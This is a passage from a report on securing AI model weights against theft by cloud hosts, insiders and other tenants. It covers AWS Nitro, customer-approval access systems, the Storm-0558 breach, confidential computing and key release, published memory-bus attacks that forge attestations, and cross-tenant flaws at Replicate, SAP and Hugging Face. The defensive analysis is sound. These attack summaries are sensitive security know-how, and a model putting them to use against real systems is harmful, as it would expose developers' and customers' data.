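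NCC did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had built particular components. It assumed AWS's statements and documents were accurate, and said it could not guarantee that the finished system matched the design. The review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro cards and the software on them, the EC2 control plane in general, and physical security. A flaw in the hypervisor's code could therefore expose a customer's memory without contradicting NCC's findings.

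NCC's conclusion is good evidence that AWS did not design an undisclosed back door for its administrators. It is much weaker evidence against a theft ordered by senior executives, because part of NCC's reasoning was that AWS has no business interest in letting its staff see customer data. An executive who wanted a copy of Claude would have such an interest, and would have authority over the people who write, approve and sign Nitro's software. Those people could in principle release a version that reads memory, though many of them would have to know about it.

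AWS also commissioned a later NCC review, which covered the AWS service that manages Kubernetes clusters for customers. AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access design* reports that more than one person must review and approve any change to that service's administrative APIs. This should stop a single dishonest engineer from adding an API that returns customer data, but it offers less protection if one manager can instruct everyone who has to approve the change.

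NCC did not assess physical security, so this argument largely leaves out the technician in the data hall. AWS's own paper, *Nitro System security in context*, says that staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data-centre floor, and that AWS logs and audits their visits. It also says that AWS does not release storage devices that held customer data until it has securely decommissioned them. These measures keep out people with no reason to be there, but they do not keep out a technician who needs to repair servers.

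### Whether the claim covers GPUs and Trainium

AWS extends its claim about ordinary servers to GPUs and other accelerators, which matters to AI developers because large models run mainly in accelerator memory. In a post about generative AI, AWS (2024) says that no Amazon employee has any mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator. It names its own Inferentia and Trainium chips and four families of GPU machines (P4, P5, G5 and G6), and says that the protection applies to all machines based on Nitro. The post also lists model weights among the data that the infrastructure operator must be unable to access.

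AWS says it has since added EC2 machines with Trainium2, Trainium3 and Nvidia's B200 and GB200 chips. The 2024 post does not list them, but its general wording covers them if they run on Nitro, as AWS says all modern EC2 machines do.

NCC's review does not independently support this extension to GPU and Trainium machines. Redford and Kuan do not mention accelerators in their analysis of the seven claims, and they finished before most of the current chips existed. A reader could easily miss this because AWS makes its claim about these machines immediately before stating that NCC validated Nitro's design.

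The claim also concerns access rather than encryption. In 2024, AWS said that Nitro already isolated customers' AI data from AWS staff, but that a fully encrypted path into the accelerator was still to come, on Trainium2 and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Without such a path, Nitro can ensure that administrators have no way to request the weights, but someone who attaches equipment to an unencrypted link might still read them.

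The position is different again if AWS sells the model through Bedrock, its service for using AI models. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that all Bedrock models run on a system called Mantle, which gives AWS staff no access to customer data. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* explains that the models run in a Bedrock account that their developers cannot enter. This reassures companies that send confidential prompts to Claude. But on Bedrock the model's developer is a supplier rather than a customer, so it should ask AWS to confirm in writing that "customer data" includes its weights.

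### Access that needs the customer's approval

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox for Azure covers cases where a Microsoft engineer needs to see customer data, often because the customer has reported a fault. The engineer first tries ordinary diagnostic tools. If these fail, the engineer requests temporary extra permissions through an internal system, which may also require a manager's approval. If the work requires direct access to customer data, Microsoft emails the customer's chosen approvers, who can refuse or grant access for the period stated in the request.

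Lockbox covers Azure's virtual machines, storage and Kubernetes service, along with Microsoft's service for OpenAI models. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, notes that Lockbox does not cover every Azure service and that a customer's global administrator has to switch it on.

Google's equivalent is Access Approval, under which a Google employee must request access and the customer can approve or refuse, or later revoke an approval (Google Cloud, *Overview of Access Approval*). Each approval is cryptographically signed so that tampering can be detected. Google holds the signing key by default, but customers can use their own, including one they keep outside Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists the main places where weights are likely to be: rented virtual machines, TPUs, storage and Google's Kubernetes service. It also lists Vertex AI, Google's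 platform for AI models, with some limitations.

Both companies allow some access without the customer's consent. Google Cloud's *Pengecualian Transparansi Akses* (Indonesian for "Access Transparency exclusions") lists the kinds of access that Google leaves out of its access logs, and the same exclusions apply to Access Approval. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Google Access Approval |
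|---|---|---|
| The customer does not reply | The request expires after four days, and the engineer gets no access | Google treats the request as dismissed after 14 days without activity |
| Emergency | Staff may act without a request to restore service, prevent data loss, or investigate a security or abuse incident | The system may approve a request automatically during an urgent outage, and logs that it did so |
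| Legal demand | Microsoft sends no request | Google sends no request if the law forbids it to tell the customer |
| Incidental access | Microsoft sends no request if an engineer comes across customer data by accident while fixing a fault | Google sends no request if the work does not target customer data, such as a query for an average across many customers |
| Automated systems | Microsoft lists no such exclusion | Google sends no request for access by its standard software, whose code has passed a review by several people |

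Microsoft says emergency access is rare and most cases do not require customer data. To prevent automatic approval, Google customers can sign approvals with their own key and combine this with a related Google control on the use of encryption keys.

Google Cloud warns that waiting for a customer to respond to an access request can greatly lengthen support times. Its service guarantees exclude disruption to the extent that Access Approval contributes to it, and it advises against the feature for projects that need high availability and rapid help. A developer that serves a model around the clock needs both, so it may hesitate to use the feature on the machines that hold its most valuable weights.

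These systems protect well against a curious or careless engineer, and offer some protection against one who wants to steal. To get approval, a dishonest engineer would have to convince the customer that an invented fault was real. However, the provider's own software enforces the approval, and the provider decides what counts as an emergency. An executive who ordered a theft could have staff declare an emergency to bypass approval, although this would leave records.

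The customer's right to approve also depends on whose account the weights are in. A developer that rents machines and runs the model itself is the customer, so it receives the approval requests. If the provider runs the model as its own service, the requests may go to the companies that use the model, or to nobody outside the provider.

### The Microsoft signing key

Approval systems control employees who ask for access, but attackers can avoid them by posing as customers, as hackers did to read Microsoft customers' email in May and June 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major cyber incidents, said in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers, known as Storm-0558, had links to the Chinese government. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce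 secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

When a user signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token signed with a secret key, and the mail system accepts tokens with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could forge tokens. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had delayed. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but another flaw let the forged tokens open government and corporate mailboxes.

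The attack involved email, and nobody has reported that the group took model weights or reached rented servers. But it exposes a weakness that neither Nitro nor Customer Lockbox is designed to fix. A host can block every request from its own administrators and still release data to an intruder who passes the control plane's checks as the customer. A thief who stole a key that the control plane used to verify developers might be able to request the weights as the developer who owns them.

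Microsoft could not tell the board how or when the group had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it. Even with full access to its own records, Microsoft could not rule out a dishonest employee.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert that the department's security team had written. The alert used a log that Microsoft at the time supplied only with a premium licence. The board recommended that providers include such logs at no extra charge.

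Microsoft also published a likely explanation of the theft in September 2023. It told the board two months later that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024. A developer whose host suffers a breach may depend on the host's account for a long time, even if it is wrong.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had launched a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, before the board reported. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve. He wrote this only days after the report, so it is early evidence at best.

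### Digital escorts on US defence systems

The other failure involved people Microsoft had deliberately chosen to help with maintenance. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica revealed that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervise the foreign engineers' work.

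The escorts had the right clearances, but ProPublica found that they often lacked the technical knowledge to judge what the engineers were doing. Even an honest escort is a weak safeguard if they cannot tell a repair from an attempt to copy data. ProPublica described a serious vulnerability but did not report that any of the engineers had stolen data.

Microsoft defended the arrangement by saying that its global support staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, according to Fox News, and that the escorts had passed background checks. It also pointed to an internal review called "Lockbox", which checks whether a request is safe (Dudley, 2025, *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department*). Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, said it assessed the escorts' technical skills and trained them.

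Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement. But a security plan that Microsoft submitted to the Defense Department, obtained by ProPublica, did not mention engineers in China or any other foreign engineers. The department had accepted a plan that omitted what it would probably have cared about most.

Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department opened an investigation and then barred its technology suppliers from using staff based in China, as Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reports. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud for other parts of the federal government. It declined to say whether it would keep using escorts or where the replacement engineers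 would be based.

A developer that uses Customer Lockbox or Access Approval takes on a job much like the escort's. Its approvers have to decide from a request and an explanation whether the work is necessary. They need enough technical knowledge to refuse a request for more access than the fault requires, and enough time to investigate while a service may be down.

### What to ask a provider

Much of the public evidence comes from the providers themselves or from reviewers they hired. A large developer can ask a provider for more evidence. Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon, for example, should give it some influence over what Amazon lets it inspect. The questions below cover what the public evidence leaves out.

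| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can any employee log in to the hosts that run our model, or read their memory? | Design documents for the exact machines, and an independent test in which specialists with administrator access try to read a dummy set of weights |
| Does the protection include accelerator memory and the links between chips? | A written statement that names each chip and machine type, and a test of the same hardware |
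| Who can change the hosts' software, and could one manager instruct all of them? | The list of approvers and their reporting lines, a sample of past approvals, and attestation of the version now running |
| Who can open a server or remove a storage device? | An inspection by the developer's own specialists, access records that they can compare with camera footage, and proof of what happened to old devices |
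| When can staff reach our data without our approval? | A full list of exclusions, and the number of emergency and automatic approvals in the past year, with a reason for each |
| If you sell our model through your own service, who approves access to the weights? | A contract that names the weights as protected data and the developer as approver, and a trial request that reaches the developer |
| What could a thief do with one of your signing keys? | The age and planned retirement date of each key, evidence that secure hardware holds it, and a test that other services reject its signatures |
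| Who carries out support work, from which countries, and who supervises them? | A list of subcontractors and locations, the supervisors' technical qualifications, and recordings of a sample of support sessions |

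## Keeping weights encrypted against the host

AWS, Microsoft and Google limit staff access with software they write and run themselves, so a developer still has to trust them to run it honestly. Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The weights stay encrypted wherever the provider's software can reach them, and the developer releases the key only to hardware that has shown which code it is running.

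Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, describe a design of this kind in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The paper assumes that the attacker may control every machine and network outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the server the TEE runs on and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. It therefore treats an administrator of the host software as a possible attacker.

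### How the key reaches the weights

The developer first encrypts the finished model. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage, because a copy is useless without the key. When a server starts up to run the model, the process has six steps:

1. The provider's software starts the TEE, and the encrypted weights arrive in it.
2. The hardware measures the code in the TEE. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program or the software that started before it.
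3. The program in the TEE creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement and the public key. This statement is the attestation.
4. The TEE sends the attestation to the developer's key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program the developer approved. If both are correct, it encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
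6. The TEE recovers the key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The TEE has no network connection of its own, so the provider's software carries every message between the TEE and the key service. That software could copy the reply in step 5, but decrypting it requires the private key, which never leaves the TEE.

Attestation shows which program is running, but a program that can decrypt the weights could also send them out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a generic loader that contains no secrets, works with many models and rarely needs to change. The developer and the provider can both read its source code. They also need evidence that the running program came from that source, since whoever compiles it could add a function that leaks the weights. One solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and checks that the results are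 identical.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the version the company was building for itself. A small loader runs on its own virtual machine, and only the loader handles decrypted data. Most of the software that serves Claude runs outside that virtual machine, where engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, which ensures several engineers have reviewed the code.

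Anthropic also acknowledged in the post that this version lacks the encrypted memory it wanted, which would resist a malicious hypervisor and some physical attacks. Methods for sharing such memory with an accelerator were not well established, so in the meantime Anthropic would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. It published the post in June 2025, a month after it promised protection from corporate espionage teams. As described, the design would protect much better against an intruder in Anthropic's own serving software than against a host. Anthropic called the work early research, so the post is weak evidence of what protects Claude today.

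### Who holds the key

The design fails if the provider can use the key without going through the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service.

| Where the key service runs | How the provider could get at the key | What the developer takes on |
|---|---|---|
| In the provider's own key service, under the developer's account | Bypass the access rules, which are the provider's software, or use its physical access to the machines | Little extra work; the service may already know how to check the provider's TEEs |
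| On a machine that the developer controls, at its own site or with another cloud company | Break into the key service, or deceive it with a false attestation | Building a secure key service, checking attestations correctly and protecting a connection over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | Break the TEE | Keeping the key through a restart, which is hard because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

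In the first arrangement, the TEE can work perfectly and still not protect the weights from the provider. The provider already stores the encrypted file and runs the service that can decrypt it, so it doesn't need to attack the TEE. An outsider who takes over the developer's administrator account doesn't need to either, because that account can change who may use the key.

If the developer holds the key elsewhere, the provider has only an encrypted file and must obtain a valid attestation to open it. The developer also gets a record of every key release, and the provider cannot edit that record. If something looks wrong, the developer can refuse further releases. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

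Without a TEE, an external key protects only the stored file, because the host can read the decrypted weights in memory. The developer also cannot recall weights by withholding the key, because servers that have already loaded the model can keep running it. If the key service fails, existing servers continue to run, but new ones cannot start.

Renting a machine from a second cloud company does not fully solve the problem either. According to the paper, the assurance fails if anyone other than the developer controls the key service and only software rules restrain them. But the second company would still need the encrypted weights, so a theft would require the two hosts to cooperate or one thief to break into both.

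The paper concludes that the developer effectively needs the third arrangement for models at RAND's SL4 and SL5, because RAND wants the key created and kept inside a TEE. RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attack.

### Mistakes the developer can make

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish flaws in the components, such as a faulty processor or a chip altered before delivery, from errors the developer makes in putting them together. The developer can do little about a hidden hardware flaw except watch for warnings and install fixes promptly, although RAND recommends that developers at SL5 employ specialists to look for unknown flaws. The developer has more control over its own errors, several of which would especially help a dishonest host.

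When the developer releases a fix for a flaw in the loader, it must also configure the key service to reject the old version. Otherwise the host can start the flawed version, which still passes attestation, and break into it after it receives the key. A TEE running in debug mode, which lets an observer inspect the program, poses a similar danger if the key service gives it the key.

The machines used to write and compile the loader are another target. An attacker who controls them can insert malicious code before anyone measures the program, and the developer may then approve the measurement of the altered version. For the same reason, the paper advises keeping outside software in the loader to a minimum.

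A host can also copy the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or for the encryption to weaken. This is a greater threat from a state that wants a dangerous capability no matter when it gets it than from a commercial rival, for whom the model loses much of its value as better ones appear. The weights are also so large that a developer that encrypts many copies with one key may exceed the amount of data the encryption method can safely protect.

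The paper covers only inference, not training or careless backups. It also leaves the security of the links between accelerators out of scope, although a large model spread over many chips depends heavily on them.

### Support on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

A TEE on the server's main processor is not enough, because the accelerator does most of the arithmetic. An accelerator with its own TEE can decrypt the weights itself and prove its configuration. Alternatively, the developer can attach an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE and block other software from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method is not fully secure, partly because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

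Nvidia has built TEE support into several generations of GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) lists the H100, H200, GB100 and GB200, along with accelerators from Graphcore. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the protection on the Blackwell generation. The system encrypts the PCIe connection between the main processor and the GPU, and the NVLink connections between GPUs in the same machine. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after attestations from both the main processor and the GPU pass the check. A developer on such a machine should depend less on the hypervisor than Anthropic expected to in 2025.

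Jain and colleagues report that the largest group of Nvidia chips this protection covers is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which fills one rack. If a model spans several racks, data crosses InfiniBand or Ethernet links that Nvidia's confidential computing does not encrypt, so the developer has to encrypt that traffic separately. A single server without TEE support also breaks the protection.

The weights also sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, because decrypting them for every piece of output would be too slow. Nvidia's hardware does control which software may read that memory. The memory is stacked inside the GPU's package rather than in a removable module, which should make it harder to tap than a server's main memory.

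Claude also runs on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs protects only some of its copies. In June 2025, Anthropic wrote that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, but did not name the exceptions. Neither that statement nor AWS's 2024 promise of an encrypted path into Trainium2 establishes what the chips of late 2026 can do. For each generation of TPU or Trainium, a developer should ask whether the chip produces its own attestation, and whether the hardware encrypts both the connection to the host and the links between chips. A provider's offer of confidential virtual machines is not enough evidence of these protections, since such a machine may protect only the main processor's memory.

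TPUs and Trainium have another problem that better engineering would not fix. An Nvidia GPU in Google's data centre carries keys from a separate company, so Google cannot simply sign a false attestation. But Google designs the TPU and Amazon designs Trainium, and if the attestation keys also come from the chip's designer, the host is vouching for its own hardware. A developer worried about a rogue administrator may accept that, but it gives little assurance against an executive who could order staff to misuse the signing system.

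### What the encryption costs

Estimates of the slowdown vary with the workload. Jain and colleagues' figure of 10 to 20 per cent extra delay is at the high end. *πCreds* (2026) cites measurements in which many language models slowed down very little, and explains that most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor and the GPU.

The two accounts are compatible, because once the weights are loaded, mainly requests and output cross that connection. In tests on smaller models, Jain and colleagues found that traffic on the PCIe link peaked during loading, at about 6 gigabytes per second out of a possible 32, and stayed well below capacity during normal use. Encrypting the link should therefore slow start-up more than it slows each answer. The slowdown would be greater for a service that keeps swapping data between the host and the GPU.

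*Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller slowdown, 2 per cent, for private language-model inference. It uses a small security monitor that runs beneath the hypervisor and controls which software can read which memory. Tyche works on ordinary processors without special security extensions, but its threat model excludes physical attacks on the memory or the PCIe connection.

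Even a few per cent of a computing bill in the tens of billions of dollars is a large sum for a frontier developer. A TEE also has an operational drawback, because it hides the workload from the provider's own security monitoring as effectively as from a thief.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

Intel and AMD processors encrypt a TEE's data before it leaves the chip for the server's main memory. In 2025, researchers showed three ways to undermine this encryption with an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and then TEE.fail, which extended interposer attacks to the DDR5 memory of newer servers (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*).

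| Attack | Access needed | Cost of the equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard of a server with the older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Isolation: the attacker could read and change memory protected by Intel's SGX; AMD's equivalent was also vulnerable |
| WireTap | Physical access to an Intel server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Secrecy, and through it attestation: the team extracted an SGX signing key |
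| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel's SGX and TDX; secrecy of keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts at a surprisingly low cost. Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, and the makers of some TEE-based products had argued that only well-equipped laboratories could mount these attacks.

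Battering RAM and TEE.fail share a root cause. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who sees an encrypted value repeat learns something about the data without breaking the cipher. Intel's earlier SGX on personal computers varied the result with every write, but could protect only up to 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues say Intel stopped varying the result so that it could protect up to a terabyte on servers.

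The extracted signing keys matter most for model weights because step 5 of the key-release sequence relies on a signature that only genuine hardware should produce. With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations on any computer. They could also present another machine's Nvidia attestation as their own, which let them run GPU workloads that passed the check without any TEE protection. A developer's key service that checked only these signatures would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, even if the developer stored that key far from the provider.

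The thief may therefore be able to obtain a signing key from one compatible machine in a workshop, without opening the server that runs the model, provided that the key service accepts attestations from any genuine processor. The thief would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service, but a cloud provider has both. The team demonstrated TEE.fail on blockchain systems, a code notebook tool, and a language model front end, but did not try to take a frontier model's weights.

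TEE.fail requires control of the operating system as well as physical access, so a technician would need an administrator's help to carry it out on a provider's own server. Once the equipment is in place, the attack takes three minutes, according to a description in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). KU Leuven says that data-centre maintenance staff could carry out Battering RAM, and that it leaves no trace.

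### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks like these from their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company does not plan a fix for TEE.fail for this reason. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's earlier position on interposer attacks, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 among the affected platforms.

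The companies are right that they published this exclusion before the attacks, but it is a large one for a technology that cloud companies offer as protection against themselves. A developer that uses these processors still has to trust its provider with physical access to the machines, as Asad and colleagues do in C8s. Intel's and AMD's processors also fall short of SL4, which requires a TEE that resists physical attack. Until they meet that requirement, the developer has to rely on the building and its guards for that protection.

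A fix is unlikely soon. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot update the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware change is unrealistic for now.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a later attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses only software, so a thief doesn't need to open the server. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside the chip and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Milan dates from 2021, and the result does not show that newer AMD processors have the same flaw. But a developer whose key service accepts Milan machines has to consider theft by someone without physical access to them. *πCreds* mentions two other attacks, one that forged attestations on AMD's system and one that let a malicious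 hypervisor read and alter memory that Intel's TDX should have protected.

### Proving where a machine stands

An ordinary attestation identifies the code and the processor but not the machine's location, so it cannot distinguish a server in Google's data centre from one on a thief's workbench. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signed statement, from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what a machine loads as it starts. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centres, so a valid certificate indicates that the TPM belongs to one of the provider's machines.

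The two statements must come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could run the workload on a private server and forward all TPM requests to a legitimate server in the cloud. To prevent this, the verifier checks that the two records of the start-up software match. It also includes a fresh random number in each request so that nobody can reuse an old response.

The strength of the link depends on what the customer rents. On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider runs the TPM as software, and the customer relies on the provider to run it honestly. A bare-metal server can have a physical TPM. The TPM's record of the host software then determines whether the signing key works, and the processor's attestation includes a fingerprint of that key. Together, these link the protected program, the host software and the physical machine, even if whoever manages the host software is dishonest.

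Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud's bare-metal servers with Intel TDX. They formally prove that it behaves like an ideal TEE that can truthfully report its location, even if the host's software is malicious. The system does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures the program at launch but lacks the running record needed for the comparison.

In Proof of Cloud, Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company will not physically tamper with its own servers, because the damage to its reputation and future revenue would far exceed any gain. They call the data centre a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". That is a fair description of a host that runs a bank's software, but it fits Google or SpaceX poorly when they host Claude. Hodak made the same economic argument against Habryka, and it is probably right most of the time. But Proof of Cloud takes it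 as a premise, so the system cannot be evidence that a host would not steal the weights.

The provider also issues the certificates that state where each machine is. An executive who wanted Claude's weights could have staff falsely certify the location of a machine in a company laboratory, or could attach an interposer to a server whose certified location is correct. The developer still depends on the data centre's locks, cameras and access records for protection against a technician.

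The formal result also assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can do so for a machine in their possession. With a key extracted from a server outside the cloud, a thief might be able to forge a processor statement that matches a genuine one from a rented cloud machine. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter defence, in which the key service accepts only individually listed processors known to be in secure places. A developer that had inspected its servers and recorded their identities could reject signatures from any other machine, but the list would need updating whenever the provider replaced a server.

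Proof of Cloud is therefore most useful against outsiders. It makes it harder for a criminal group with its own server to pose as part of Google's cloud. It also helps a company whose confidential data passes through an AI service confirm which cloud hosts the service, instead of having to take that on trust.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM is meant to protect the weights that confidential computing leaves readable in the GPU's memory. Encrypting them would slow the model down, so Jain and colleagues rearrange them instead. A thief who copies the raw memory gets the pieces of the model in the wrong order. They aim to make reassembling the model cost more than training an equivalent one.

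The software shuffles the order in which the model's layers enter the GPU and scatters each layer over separate blocks of memory, which it can rearrange later. It also fills the connection between the host and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over the same link. The GPU keeps a map of the blocks, so the model runs normally.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs with three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They gave the attacker generous help, including knowledge of the model's architecture and a correct answer to check each reconstruction against.

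- **Copying the GPU's memory.** Without CloakLM, they reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With it, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time.
- **Listening to the PCIe connection.** Without CloakLM, they recovered a small image-type neural network perfectly. With the layers shuffled, the copy's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between its two possible answers.
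- **Slowing down a copy.** The extra traffic increased the time needed to take 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

They measured no slowdown in the models' answers when they shuffled the memory only occasionally. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to the loading time, depending on the model's size.

These results are encouraging for such a low-overhead defence, but they come from small models and from attacks designed for an orderly memory layout. The team simulated the listening device in the PCIe test in software. In the memory test, one method of reassembly did not succeed within eight hours, but a thief who has copied the weights can try other methods for months. Every block still contains real, readable weights, and a better way to recognise which blocks belong together could defeat the scheme.

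CloakLM relies on an intact hypervisor, so it works best against a technician with a probe or an intruder on a neighbouring machine, either of whom can copy the memory without getting the map.

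## Preventing attacks from other customers of the same cloud

An intruder on a neighbouring machine may be another customer of the same cloud. Almost anyone can open an account, run a program on the provider's machines and look for a way past the barriers between customers. The provider may be honest and want to stop the intruder as much as the developer does.

A tenant could reach someone else's weights in four ways:

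1. Through a network or storage service that several tenants share, if it does not check who is asking.
2. Through the control plane, if a flaw lets one customer use the permissions of the provider or of another customer.
3. By escaping from a container or a virtual machine onto the host, where other tenants' programs also run.
4. Through a shared accelerator, by reading data that another tenant left in its memory or by inferring data from the chip's behaviour.

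A container packages a program with the files it needs. Containers are a weaker barrier than virtual machines because all the containers on a host share the core of its operating system, whereas each virtual machine has its own.

Most of the public evidence comes from the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz has commercial reasons to publicise flaws at other companies because it sells tools for finding them and, according to The Hacker News (2025), is owned by Google. But Replicate, SAP, Nvidia and Microsoft all acknowledged the flaws Wiz reported to them.

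### Intercepting requests at Replicate

Replicate runs AI models that its customers upload in containers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a flaw that the company reported to Replicate in January 2024. An attacker needed only an account and a malicious container to exploit it.

Wiz could not easily escape from its container to the host, but the container shared a network with a helper program that Replicate trusted, and Wiz could read and alter that program's traffic. The traffic went to a queue that held requests from many customers. Wiz redirected a request from a second account of its own, received the prompt and the model's output, and showed that it could change the output. Wiz says an attacker could also have sent requests to customers' private models. That is a serious breach, though it would have given the attacker use of those models rather than a copy of their weights.

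In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), Replicate reports that the attack required unencrypted traffic and a container with low-level access to the shared network. Replicate already knew it should encrypt the traffic but thought network isolation gave it time to do so. It had missed that the two containers shared a network. Replicate removed the low-level access on 2 February and has encrypted the traffic since 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

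Replicate had planned two of the independent layers of defence that RAND recommends, but it postponed the second because it was confident in the first.

Jain and colleagues describe a network risk that is more relevant to large models. A provider's management network connects servers that belong to different customers. If the provider has not separated them properly, a customer elsewhere in the data centre may reach memory that servers open to one another for fast transfers. Jain and colleagues base this on earlier research, not on a known theft from a cloud. They also cite the XZ Utils backdoor, in which one compromised software package offered a way into otherwise isolated machines.

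### From customer to administrator at SAP

A weakness in the shared network of SAP AI Core, a platform on which companies train and run AI models, let Wiz researchers take control of the whole service. They started as an ordinary customer with basic permissions. The platform is designed to let customers run their own code, but a filter restricted what that code could contact. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that the researchers got around the filter and found several internal services that required no password.

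Six file stores held customers' code and training data, in folders labelled by customer. Another service, which installed software on the cluster, accepted instructions from anyone who could reach it. Wiz used it to become an administrator of the cluster. An attacker with that access could have read other customers' models and datasets, and taken the keys that customers had given SAP for their accounts at AWS, Microsoft's Azure and elsewhere.

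SAP had effectively treated everything inside its network as trustworthy. Wiz argues that if the internal services had required authentication, the attack would have been a minor incident. It also blames the way Kubernetes links the provider's control systems to the machines that run customers' code, through shared identities, hardware and networks.

Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP released a first fix on 16 February. On 28 February, Wiz reported two new flaws that had let it bypass the fix. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised through the flaws.

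### Borrowed identities at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts a large public collection of AI models, along with private ones. In research published in 2024, Wiz uploaded an altered copy of a small language model in the pickle format, whose files can run code when someone loads them. Hugging Face scans these files and flags dangerous ones, but at the time it still ran them because many of its users relied on the format.

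Once its code was running, Wiz exploited an insecure default setting in Amazon's Kubernetes service to obtain the identity of the server underneath its container. Wiz describes this problem as fairly common. The server's identity gave access to passwords and keys that could have led to other customers' models.

A second weakness affected Spaces, the service on which Hugging Face's customers run AI applications. The system that built these applications stored them in a registry shared by many customers, and Wiz found that it could read and overwrite everything there. Unless the key service requires attestation, a thief with this access could expose even encrypted weights by replacing the program that loads and decrypts them.

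Wiz recommended that Hugging Face block containers from obtaining a server's identity and require authentication even for internal registries. Hugging Face worked with Wiz on the fixes and adopted Wiz's scanning tools.

### ChaosDB in Azure

The three services above are small compared with the largest clouds, but Microsoft's Azure also had a severe flaw of this kind in 2021. The flaw, which Wiz called ChaosDB, affected Cosmos DB, Azure's main database service. Wiz says any Azure user could gain full control of another customer's database without prior access. The flaw put thousands of organisations at risk.

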